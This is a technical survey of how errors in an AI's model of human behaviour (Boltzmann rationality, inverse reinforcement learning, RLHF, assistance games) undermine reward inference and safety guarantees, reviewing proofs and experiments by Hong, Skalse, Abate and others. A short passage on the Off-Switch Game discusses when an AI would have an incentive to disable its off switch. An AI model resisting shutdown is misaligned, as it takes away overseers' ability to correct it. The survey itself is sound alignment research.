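# How errors in an AI's model of human behavior affect its safety and alignment guarantees

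## Human models and the guarantees built on them

A human model is an AI system's assumption about how a person's behavior depends on their goals and situation. Systems that learn what people want need one, and so do robots and cars that move among people. The model may be a short formula or a neural network trained on recordings of behavior, but either kind simplifies, and real people depart from it. These departures matter because researchers have proved guarantees about such systems, for instance that a flying robot will keep its chance of hitting someone below 1%. A guarantee is a proved statement that holds if its stated assumptions hold, and the human model is one of those assumptions.

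For most complex tasks, nobody can write down a good reward function, a numerical description of what the person wants, so designers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer one from what the person does. But behavior is evidence about goals only under an assumption about how the two are related. Suppose someone takes the stairs every morning, past a working lift. If she picks what she likes best, she prefers the stairs. If she picks what she likes least, she prefers the lift. If she climbs out of pure habit, her choice isn't evidence of what she prefers.

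In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a reward function and a "planner", the rule that turns the reward into behavior. They proved that any behavior is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that behavior whatever the reward. More observation doesn't help, since the proof already assumes the AI knows how the person acts in every situation. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because reversing both the planner and the reward gives another explanation that fits the same behavior and is about as simple. To infer the reward, the AI therefore needs assumptions about how it relates to behavior that don't come from the behavioral data.

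Any model of how human preferences produce behavior will be partly wrong, whoever supplies it. Misspecification is a difference between the model and people's actual behavior that remains even with more data under the same model. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect that some misspecification will always remain, because a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioral psychology.

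### The Boltzmann formula

In the usual human model, a state is the situation at one moment, an action is something the person can do in it, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function assigns a number to each step. Actions have later consequences, so the total reward over time is what counts. Most models give distant rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts for 0.73. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the discounted total a person can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. Turning into a slow side street gains a driver nothing at that moment, but it can have a high Q if it avoids a traffic jam.

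Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that people choose an action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value):

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over every available action a′.

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows without limit, the person takes only the best ones. In between, the person makes mistakes, but worse mistakes are less likely. Some papers use the inverse of β, so a high number means many mistakes.

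*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the Boltzmann formula to many kinds of feedback by treating each as a choice from a set of options, where each option corresponds to something the robot might do. Someone who hits a robot's off button could have done nothing, so the press is evidence that stopping was better than what the robot was about to do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan justify the formula by showing that it follows from assuming that a person settles, on average, for a result within some margin of the best, and assuming as little as possible beyond that. A wider margin gives a lower β. They acknowledge that the approach is weaker when nobody shows the person an explicit list of options, because the AI then has to guess what the options were.

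With two options the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of human comparisons. Writing r for the reward of an option,

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(A) − r(B)])).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this form. Developers fit a reward model to human judgments, such as which of two chatbot answers is better, and then train the AI to score well on it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward gap, so developers cannot tell from comparisons alone whether a judge is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

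### Three assumptions about people

Boltzmann rationality usually travels with two companions, fixed preferences and stationary behavior. All three can fail in quite ordinary ways.

Under Boltzmann rationality, a person's mistakes scatter around the best action, but real mistakes often go in one direction. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions a person steering a robotic arm with unfamiliar controls, whose mistakes can lead the robot to infer the wrong goal. If a beginner keeps overshooting to the left, a robot using the Boltzmann model will infer that the beginner wants the object on the left, and each further overshoot will strengthen that inference.

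If a person's preferences are fixed, one reward function describes that person throughout. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. A single static reward function cannot represent this change in her preferences, so it leaves out the question of whether the assistant should follow her earlier preferences or her later ones.

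Behavior is stationary if it follows the same rule throughout, unaffected by learning, fatigue or adaptation to the AI. It can be non-stationary even when preferences don't change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) describes a film viewer who tries a range of genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. The viewer's taste never changes, but a recommender that treats the early experiments as settled choices will infer a taste the viewer does not have.

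### What each kind of system promises

Reward learning, which includes IRL and RLHF, has a conditional guarantee that the learned reward is correct. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, then enough behavior reveals the reward function, up to some ambiguity. Skalse and Abate found that this ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the AI learned the reward function, but may not be in a new one.

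The word "if" carries a good deal of weight, as a comparison by Abdel Sadek and colleagues makes plain. They considered two classes of people who are still learning. In one class, choices follow the Boltzmann formula and the person's own estimates of value converge on the truth. A simple count of past choices then yields reward estimates whose average error shrinks toward zero. The other class is broader: all that is known is that the person's average shortfall against the best policy fades over time. Here the AI can still learn which action is best, simply by copying the person's latest choice. It cannot in general learn how much better that action is. For every inference method there is some person in this class on whom its average error never fades. Both classes consist of people who eventually do well, and yet the guarantee that survives is different. (What happens to people just outside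 an assumed class is a further matter, on which Hong and colleagues proved both an alarming theorem and a comforting one.)

An assistance game changes the setting from observation to cooperation. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and researchers still use that title as a second name for the framework. The game consists of:

- a set of states, with a set of actions for the human and another for the AI;
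- a rule for how the state changes after both have acted;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players share, where the parameters θ encode the human's goal;
- a starting distribution over states and goals, known to both, and a discount factor.

Only the human sees θ. Since the human and the AI receive the same reward, both benefit when the AI tries to learn what the human wants and the human helps it do so.

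If the person follows the assumed policy, an AI that plays the best response to that policy earns the highest expected reward any AI could earn with that person. The two might still do better together if the person acted differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a person who performs a task expertly, as if no robot were watching, is in general not playing the human half of the best pair of policies, because an expert performance is not always the best way to teach the robot. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) stress how much of the person's policy the AI needs to know to interpret a single action. For example, an AI can infer a builder's goal from a block placed on top of a tower only if it knows where the builder would have put the block given a different goal. In *AssistanceZero*, which presents an assistant that helps people build houses in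 Minecraft, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) count the need for an accurate human model as one of the two main obstacles to using assistance games at scale.

Instead of relying on a fixed model of the human, an AI could learn as it goes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over many rounds, the average reward of the human and AI together reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. The human's goal may change from round to round, provided the changes do not depend on how the game has gone. The assistant's side is flexible, but the guarantee demands a lot of the person, who must compute a joint plan for both players from the whole history of goals each round and then play the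 human half of it.

Assistance games can also guarantee that an AI defers to the human. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that an AI whose objective is to satisfy the human's preferences has no incentive to disable its off switch if the human is rational about when to press it.

Interaction-aware control uses human models to plan for machines that share physical space with people. An ordinary planner predicts where people will go and avoids them, while an interaction-aware planner relies on how they will respond to the machine. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built one in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, modeling the other driver as an optimal planner. The optimization produced a car that backs up slightly at an intersection to get a human driver to go first, though nobody had programmed any signals.

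People want a limit on the chance that such a machine will cause harm. Planners that predict people's reactions do better in practice but have come without safety guarantees, according to *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025). The clearest guarantees are for planners that leave out those reactions. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proved one for a small quadcopter in a room with a walking person. Roughly, the chance of a collision stays under a chosen threshold (1% in the demonstration) if the person does not react to the robot and moves as a Boltzmann model predicts, with a β that the robot keeps re-estimating.

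Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that does not use the Boltzmann formula. Engineers record, say, 99 pedestrians, measure how far each strayed from the predicted path, and take the 95th smallest deviation as a safety radius. If the next pedestrian comes from the same population and behaves under the same conditions, the probability of staying within that radius is at least 95%. The guarantee therefore still depends on a human model, namely the assumption that the next person will be like the recorded ones. Implementation can also introduce error. The robot in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) did not exactly meet its stated 99% safety level because the neural network that set its safety margin was imperfect.

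### Where the error enters

An error in an AI's model of human behavior can do damage when the AI infers something from a person's behavior, when it decides what to do, and when the person reacts to the decision. One small example illustrates all three steps.

A person chooses between A and B. On the first hypothesis A is worth 1 more than B to this person, and on the second B is worth 1 more than A. The AI gives the two equal odds and then sees one choice of A. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to that choice, which under the Bradley–Terry model is

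[1 / (1 + exp(−β))] / [1 / (1 + exp(β))] = exp(β).

An AI that assumes β = 5 arrives at odds of 148 to 1, so it is 99.3% sure of the first hypothesis. If β is really 1, the odds should be 2.7 to 1 and the AI should be 73.1% sure. It still favors the right hypothesis given the evidence, but it is overconfident. A person with β = 1 picks the worse option 27% of the time, so the AI will be wrong in 27% of such cases, instead of the roughly one in 150 expected at 99.3% confidence.

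The AI can order A immediately, with a loss of 1 if the person wanted B, or first ask which one the person wants, with a loss of 0.1. It calculates that ordering has an expected loss of 0.007, so it orders. With the correct β, the expected loss of ordering is 0.27, so it should have asked. In assistance games and in traffic, the AI also uses the human model to predict what the person will do next.

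When A arrives, the person keeps it because returning it is a nuisance. If the AI counts this as a second free choice of A, its odds rise to about 22,000 to 1, even though its own order produced the evidence.

The same loop undermines the pedestrian's safety radius. Suppose the engineers recorded pedestrians in front of a slow car, and the deviations were small. The resulting small radius lets the car plan a faster approach, but people cross differently in front of a fast car, so the 95% guarantee is no longer proven. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that new recordings do not simply fix this, because they change the radius, which changes the car's plan, which in turn changes how pedestrians walk.

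## How far small errors in a human model distort the inferred reward

Every human model is partly wrong, so the reliability of reward learning depends on how much errors in the model distort the inferred reward. If a slightly better model reliably gives a slightly better reward, researchers can make AI systems safer by gradually improving their human models. If a tiny error can make the inferred reward badly wrong, a nearly correct model may be no safer than a poor one. Hong and colleagues proved one theorem supporting each possibility and were optimistic overall. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors the standard models tolerate, and concluded that inverse reinforcement learning can be highly sensitive to them. The two sets of results are compatible, although they appear contradictory.

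Hong and colleagues describe the unknown reward by one or more numbers θ, such as the reward for reaching a goal. The AI picks the θ under which its human model gives the observed behavior the highest probability, a method known as maximum likelihood. The error in the reward is the squared distance between this θ and the true one. The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

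KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)],

where p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, q(a) is the probability in the AI's model, and the sum runs over all actions. If someone takes the stairs 80% of the time and the model puts it at 70%, the KL divergence is 0.026. It is zero when the two agree, and infinite if the person ever does something the model rules out.

### A person built to mislead

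The alarming theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel by any angle. Take any human model and any finite record of behavior. Hong and colleagues proved that there is a possible person whose behavior is as close as one likes to the model, in every state and for every reward, and about whom the AI is still badly wrong. The error is about half the width of the range of parameters that the AI considers. (The published constant is somewhat larger, but it can't hold when the AI's estimate falls in the middle of the range, because no value is then more than half the width away.)

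The proof takes the value the AI has inferred from the recorded actions and picks a true value θ* far from it. It then constructs a person who follows the AI's model exactly, except that if the reward is θ*, the person is strongly drawn to actions within narrow ranges of width δ around the recorded ones. Someone who knew about this exception would infer θ* from the record, but the AI's model omits it, so the AI keeps its original estimate. Because actions are continuous, the ranges can be made so narrow that the person hardly ever acts within them, and the KL divergence shrinks as δ does.

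Hong and colleagues give an example with a single action between 0 and 1. Low actions have higher reward when θ is near 0, and high actions do when θ is near 1. The AI sees one action, at exactly 1, and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but a person with such a low θ is a billion times more likely to choose an action in a tiny interval around 1 than the AI's model predicts. If δ is 10⁻¹², this person chooses an action in that interval about three times in 10,000, and the KL divergence is about 0.006, less than in the staircase example. Yet the AI's estimate of θ is off by almost the entire range.

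Such a person seems unlikely to exist. The quirk must occur at exactly the recorded actions, so whoever designs the person needs to see the data first. The theorem requires every recorded action to be the person's most likely one, but with continuous actions this means only that the probability density peaks there, and a very narrow peak contains almost no probability. A longer record of the same person would therefore consist almost entirely of ordinary actions, which point to the right θ. Hong and colleagues also consider the case unlikely in practice.

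### A bound on the average error

The paper's reassuring theorem excludes such people by assuming strong log-concavity. A human model is strongly log-concave if, for every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with some fixed curvature c > 0. The curve then has at most one peak and no flat stretches. The misleading person violates this condition because the probability of the recorded actions jumps at θ*.

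Write π* for the person's actual policy, π̃ for the AI's model of it and θ̃ for the inferred parameters. The theorem is

E ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[ KL(π*(· | s; θ*) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ*)) ],

where the average on the right runs over the states that the person visits. Halving the average KL divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

To prove the bound, let L(θ) be the average of −log π̃(a | s; θ) over everything the person does. The AI chooses θ̃ to minimize L. Since L has curvature of at least c, L(θ*) exceeds L(θ̃) by at least c/2 times the squared distance between θ̃ and θ*. A perfect model of the person would achieve the lowest possible average. L(θ*) is above that average by exactly the KL divergence, and L(θ̃) can't be below it, so L(θ*) exceeds L(θ̃) by at most the KL divergence. Combining the two inequalities gives the bound. This proof needs log-concavity only for the AI's model,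 while Hong and colleagues also assume it for the person. It also avoids the last step of their proof, which drops a term as though it were a KL divergence, even though the term isn't guaranteed to be nonnegative.

The theorem holds only in the population limit (effectively unlimited data), because Hong and colleagues assume that the true θ is the exact best fit to the data under the true model of the person. Random finite samples need not satisfy this assumption, even though the theorem's average over datasets suggests that it covers them. If the AI's model were perfect, the right-hand side would be zero, which would imply that the AI could infer θ exactly from as few as ten choices, and that is impossible.

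In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study finite samples using maximum causal entropy, a close relative of Boltzmann rationality in which the modeled person maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions random. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they proved that the squared distance between the AI's estimate and the best-fitting parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The distance gives more weight to parameters that affect behavior more. Their result holds even if no parameters fit the person exactly, but in that case the best-fitting parameters may differ from the true ones, and more demonstrations won't close that gap. Hong and colleagues' theorem limits the size of this remaining gap.

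The limit is looser when c is smaller. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, let θ be the reward gap between two options and p the probability of choosing the first. The curvature is then p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the curvature is 0.25, which would make 2/c equal to 8. But c can be no larger than the smallest curvature over the whole range of θ. If gaps of up to 5 are possible, p can reach 99.3%, where the curvature is only 0.0066, and 2/c rises to about 300. Once someone nearly always picks the same option, their behavior barely changes as the preference gets stronger, so even a small error in the model can correspond to a large error in θ.

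Hong and colleagues also worked out what the KL divergence can be for two common kinds of human error. In the first, the person has false beliefs about the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. Let Δ be the largest total difference between the believed and the actual probabilities for any action, |A| the number of actions, R_max the largest reward and γ the discount factor. Then

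average KL ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)².

In the second, the person is myopic and discounts at γ* where the AI assumes γ̃:

average KL ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)].

Both limits shrink in proportion to the size of the bias, but they are very large. With five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the first limit is 75,000 × Δ. Even a belief that is off by 0.01 gives a limit of 750, which rules out almost nothing.

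### Tests with simulated people and ten real ones

In simulations, the errors were far smaller than these limits allow. Hong and colleagues set up three small grids, each with a goal, some lava and a waypoint where the traveler could stop for a reward of 1. The goal was worth θ, which the AI had to infer as a value between 1 and 4. The true value was 3. Travelers went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated that risk and headed past the lava to the goal when the waypoint was the safer choice. An AI that assumes people's beliefs are accurate can mistake this for a stronger desire for the goal. Others were myopic and settled too readily for the nearby waypoint. In both cases the error in θ grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did, because the same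 false belief changed behavior much more in one grid than in the others.

The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The AI had to infer θ, here the pad's horizontal position, from how the pilot flew. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines would push, and others hadn't finished learning the game. Each inference used 10,000 observations. The results followed the same pattern as on the grids.

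Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version with simplified controls. The players tended not to account for gravity, and they often crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-center. The researchers trained an imitator on the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human. They then gave the AI a series of human models, each a mixture of a near-optimal pilot and the imitator. The error in the inferred position shrank as the imitator's share grew, and no small modeling error produced a terrible estimate.

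This is good evidence that the misleading person is rare, but the test was easy. The AI's models moved straight toward the correct model because it was the last in the series. A researcher who corrects one bias in a real human model may leave in place another bias that used to offset it. The test also pooled the recordings of ten players, which turned differences between them into random variation within a single imaginary player. The AI had only one number to infer, so it had little opportunity to explain the behavior by a strange reward.

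### When two rewards count as close

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue against measuring error in the inferred reward by ordinary numerical distance. A reward that favors A over B by 0.01 is numerically very close to one that favors B over A by 0.01, but the two lead to opposite choices. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers greatly but leads to the same choices.

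Scale is only one of the ways in which rewards can differ without any practical consequence. Behavior often fits many rewards equally well, a problem known as partial identifiability. Three kinds of change leave the ranking of all policies intact:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The person in effect receives an advance on entering a state and repays it on leaving. Over the whole course of events, the discounted terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no action can affect.
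- Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. A coin toss that pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails becomes a sure payment of 5.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution of reward across successor states turns one into the other. The behavior of a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β fixes the scale but reveals nothing about shaping or redistribution. Since neither of these changes the ranking of policies, the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the environment stays the same.

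The STARC (standardized reward comparison) distance ignores all three changes. It is computed by replacing each reward with the shortest one that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each replacement is divided by its length, and the STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the results. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order. Any reward that ranks some policies above others is 0.5 away from one that ranks all policies equally, so an error of that size is no better than having learned nothing. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards, although rewards at right angles to each other are 0.71 apart.

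When an AI uses the wrong reward to choose between policies, its worst possible loss, as a share of the gap between the best and the worst policy, lies between two fixed multiples of the STARC distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. Any other distance that bounds the worst-case loss in this way agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

With a distance in hand, Skalse and Abate can define robustness. They treat a human model as a function that turns each reward into a policy. The AI assumes the function f, while the person actually follows g. With unlimited data the AI knows the person's policy g(R) exactly, and it settles on some reward that would produce the same policy under f. The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if:

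- whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε;
- whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance is again at most ε, so the AI would do well if its model were right;
- f can produce every policy that g can, so the AI never sees behavior its model cannot explain;
- f and g are not the same function.

The first condition is the hardest to satisfy because it must hold for every pair of rewards.

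### What the standard models tolerate

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate required the AI to exactly recover either the full ranking of policies or at least the optimal policies.

A wrong β leaves the full ranking intact because behavior depends only on the product of β and the reward. If an AI assumes β = 5 for a person whose β is 1, it infers a reward one-fifth of the true size. A wrong β also causes overconfidence after a single choice, but this disappears once the AI has seen enough choices. The size of the inferred reward still matters if the AI has to weigh the preference against a downside whose size it knows independently, such as the inconvenience of interrupting the person with a question.

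β is also the only thing the AI may get wrong if it is to recover the full ranking. It has to be a single number for all states, although it may depend on the person's reward in any way whatever. Someone who is careful at work and careless at home has two values of β, and the AI may then misjudge how much is at stake in each place.

An AI can recover the optimal policies despite much more error in its human model. The Boltzmann model recovers them if, in every state, the person takes every action with some probability and takes optimal actions most often. Nothing else about the mistakes matters. Suppose a commuter takes the best route on 50% of days, the second-best on 10% and the worst on 40%. An AI with the Boltzmann model correctly identifies the best route but ranks the worst above the second-best. If roadworks close the best route, it will recommend the worst one.

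A model in which people always act optimally tolerates no misspecification. It treats every action the person takes as optimal and every action the person never takes as inferior, so the inferred reward is wrong if the person takes a suboptimal action or never takes an optimal one. A maximum causal entropy model, however, still recovers the full ranking if the AI is wrong only about the weight on randomness, which plays much the same role as β.

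The 2024 paper also gives an exact condition for the case where small errors in the ranking are acceptable. The Boltzmann model is ε-robust to a bias exactly when the biased person behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward is slightly different from the biased person's real one. Leaving aside changes that don't affect the ranking, the two rewards may differ by at most sin(2 arcsin ε), roughly 2ε, times the length of the real reward's smallest equivalent version. (The 2024 paper allowed only half as much, and Skalse and Abate corrected the constant in their later synthesis.)

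Many biases that barely affect behavior do not meet this condition. Skalse and Abate proved that no continuous human model is robust to all small perturbations of the person's policy. A model is continuous if small changes to the reward cause only small changes in behavior. Suppose A is worth 0.01 more than B to someone with β = 1, who therefore picks A 50.25% of the time. If B is on the right, a slight habit of reaching for whatever is on the right could lower that to 49.75%, and the AI would then infer that the person prefers B. The STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards would be 1, the largest possible, although the behavior changed by only half a percentage point.

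The example depends on a person who hardly cares, so it is natural to exclude very small rewards. In a finite environment, the Boltzmann model tolerates sufficiently small perturbations if the part of the reward that affects the ranking has both a minimum and a maximum size. The maximum is necessary because a person with very large rewards almost always takes the best action, so their behavior reveals little about anything else. Skalse and Abate showed that setting a fixed length for the whole reward doesn't help, because potential shaping can supply nearly all of that length while the part that affects the ranking stays tiny.

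### Small errors in the discount rate or the dynamics

Skalse and Abate's most striking results concern the discount factor and the dynamics. Potential shaping makes no difference to the predictions of any standard model. A model with this property is not ε-robust to any error in the discount factor, however small, for any ε below 0.5, unless actions in the environment have no effect on what happens next.

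Suppose that a person discounts at 0.99 and the AI assumes 0.98. Add 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the person's reward. At a discount factor of 0.99 this is potential shaping, so the person behaves exactly as before. At 0.98, the harmless addition would have been 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a term is left over:

[0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − [0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] = 0.01Φ(s′).

If Φ is 1,000 in some states and zero in the others, the leftover term adds 10 for every step into a state where Φ is 1,000, which far outweighs rewards of size 1.

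In a three-state example from the 2024 paper, a walker can go straight home or stop at a café on the way. Suppose the reward for entering the café rises by 990 and the reward for leaving it falls by 1,000. For someone who discounts at 0.99, the value of the detour changes by 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. At 0.98, it changes by 990 − 980 = 10, which may well make the detour the better choice.

Two walkers, one with the original reward and one with the altered reward, therefore behave identically at a discount factor of 0.99, and the AI infers the same reward for both. At 0.98, their rewards can rank the two routes differently, so the AI must be wrong about at least one walker. Evaluating the rewards at 0.99 instead doesn't help. The AI fits the behavior at 0.98, so it cannot distinguish rewards that differ by shaping at 0.98, and those rewards can rank the routes differently at 0.99. Bringing the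 two discount factors closer together doesn't help either, because a larger Φ makes up for a smaller gap.

Errors in the dynamics cause the same trouble through redistribution. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person moves around a grid that may be slippery. On the slippery grid, the command "right" moves the person straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other commands slip in the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these three moves, while another gives 2 for each diagonal move and −1 for the straight one. Leftward moves get the same amounts with the signs reversed. Both rewards then average 1 for the command "right" on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where "right" always moves the person straight right, the first reward gives 1 for the command and the second gives −1. If the person wrongly believes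 that the grid is slippery, the AI cannot tell from their behavior which of the two rewards is theirs.

### How both sets of results can be true

Hong and colleagues proved that a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect on the inferred reward, while Skalse and Abate proved that it can distort it severely. Much of the difference comes from the rewards they allow. On Hong and colleagues' grids, the only unknown is the value of the goal. No choice of θ produces a reward that gives 990 for entering a square and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it, so an AI with a slightly wrong discount factor can only adjust the value of the goal. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward unless they state otherwise. The two results are consistent even then, because Hong and colleagues' limit for myopia is proportional to the largest reward and so grows with Φ.

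The choice of distance between rewards also matters, as the nearly indifferent person shows. The true difference in value between A and B is 0.01, and the AI infers −0.01, so the squared error is 0.0004. The KL divergence between the person's actual choices and the model's prediction is about 0.00005. Hong and colleagues' limit is this divergence multiplied by 2/c, which is about 8 near an even choice. The limit is therefore about 0.0004, and the error just meets it. Their theorem holds even though the AI has the preference backward. How serious this is depends on what is at stake. The person loses only 0.01 by getting B, but STARC measures losses relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. That gap is also 0.01 here, so the relative loss is 100%.

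Hong and colleagues also average over the states the person visits, and they evaluate the human model only at the person's actual reward. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for all rewards at once, but they note that their definition also works with a restricted set of likely rewards. If the true reward is in that set with 95% probability and the AI always chooses a reward from it, robustness within the set gives a guarantee that holds with 95% probability.

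The reassuring theorem also bounds only the error in θ, not the harm from acting on the wrong θ. Hong and colleagues say they cannot bound that harm without knowing where the AI will use the reward, because some environments greatly amplify small differences between rewards.

### Which assumptions suit people

When a task is simple and familiar, people probably take an optimal action more often than any other. But the condition has to hold in every state, and the Lunar Lander players, who kept crashing in much the same way, probably failed it often. Sensible caution can also violate the condition, because an optimal action is the best one for someone who makes no mistakes afterward. Skalse and Abate mention a traveler who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing one connection would add more time than the faster route saves. If this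 traveler chooses the direct train on most days, an AI that uses the Boltzmann model will infer that they like something about the direct train for its own sake.

Whether strong log-concavity holds is harder to judge. It is a natural assumption for a direct choice between two outcomes, since someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. But in tasks with several steps, the same action can serve different goals. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is optimal if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. A person who moves up might have a low θ or a high one, so the curve has two peaks. The 2024 paper criticizes Hong and colleagues for leaving open whether the condition normally holds.

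An AI cannot realistically get the discount factor exactly right. Estimates of how people discount vary widely, and many behavioral studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving more weight to a delay when it is near. No single discount factor can reproduce this pattern. People also have false beliefs about dynamics. For example, they tend to underestimate inertia and overestimate their control over chance events. Because an AI cannot rely on having correct values for these parameters, the main hope for robust inference is to limit which rewards it considers.

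Some limits on the rewards an AI considers are easy to defend, such as ruling out a reward that represents someone's liking for cafés as a huge bonus for entering and a slightly larger penalty for leaving. It is harder to exclude such rewards without also excluding the true one. Skalse and Abate found that an error in the discount factor no longer prevents the AI from recovering the optimal policies if only a single transition carries reward, but few human goals are that simple. Restricting the reward to a short list of features also excludes the absurd rewards. But if the list for a walking route contains only distance and time, an AI can't learn that someone prefers quiet streets, and it will attribute their detours to something else.

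Watching people in more than one environment also reduces the ambiguity. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the AI choose the dynamics under which an expert demonstrates a task, for instance by changing the friction of the objects that a robot handles. This helps because a change to the reward that doesn't affect behavior under one set of dynamics often does under another. They proved that the loss from using the learned reward falls roughly in proportion to 1/n over n rounds of demonstrations, and in their experiments the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The setting avoids the café problem because rewards are weighted sums of known features with limited weights, and tasks have a fixed length with no discounting. If the AI's human model is wrong, for example because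 it assumes the wrong β, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the behavior that the model treats as optimal.

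## Systematic human biases and attempts to learn them

People have systematic biases, such as impatience or a habit of overlooking options. How much a bias misleads an AI depends mainly on whether the AI's model of human behavior includes it, and surprisingly little on how much the bias worsens people's choices. An AI with the right model can even learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

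### Biases that reveal more than rational behavior

It is hard to measure this with real people, because nobody has their true reward function to compare with the AI's answer. Asking them what they want doesn't settle the matter, since the same biases may affect what they report. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated the people. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V(s) of being in state s for someone who plans perfectly:

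V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A planner solves it by applying the right-hand side again and again until the values stop changing. Each simulated bias alters one part of the equation. An optimist inflates the probability P of outcomes with high value. A loss-averse person gives extra weight to negative rewards. A myopic person applies the update only h times, so nothing more than h steps away counts.

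In the first experiments, Chan and colleagues gave the AI the type of bias and its exact strength. The AI observed people in 20 small random environments and used Bayes' rule to choose among 64 possible reward functions. Its score was log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. After 30 observed steps, seven of the eight types of bias, all but loss aversion, gave a better score than perfect rationality in at least one setting. Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

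A bias helps an AI infer a person's reward when it makes behavior depend more on that reward. One of the test environments was an icy five-by-five grid with a hole and two prizes. If the larger prize is worth 4, a rational person takes the detour around the hole to reach it, whether the smaller prize is worth 1 or nothing. A myopic person who plans five steps ahead goes for the smaller prize if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth nothing, so only the myopic person's route reveals anything about the smaller prize's value.

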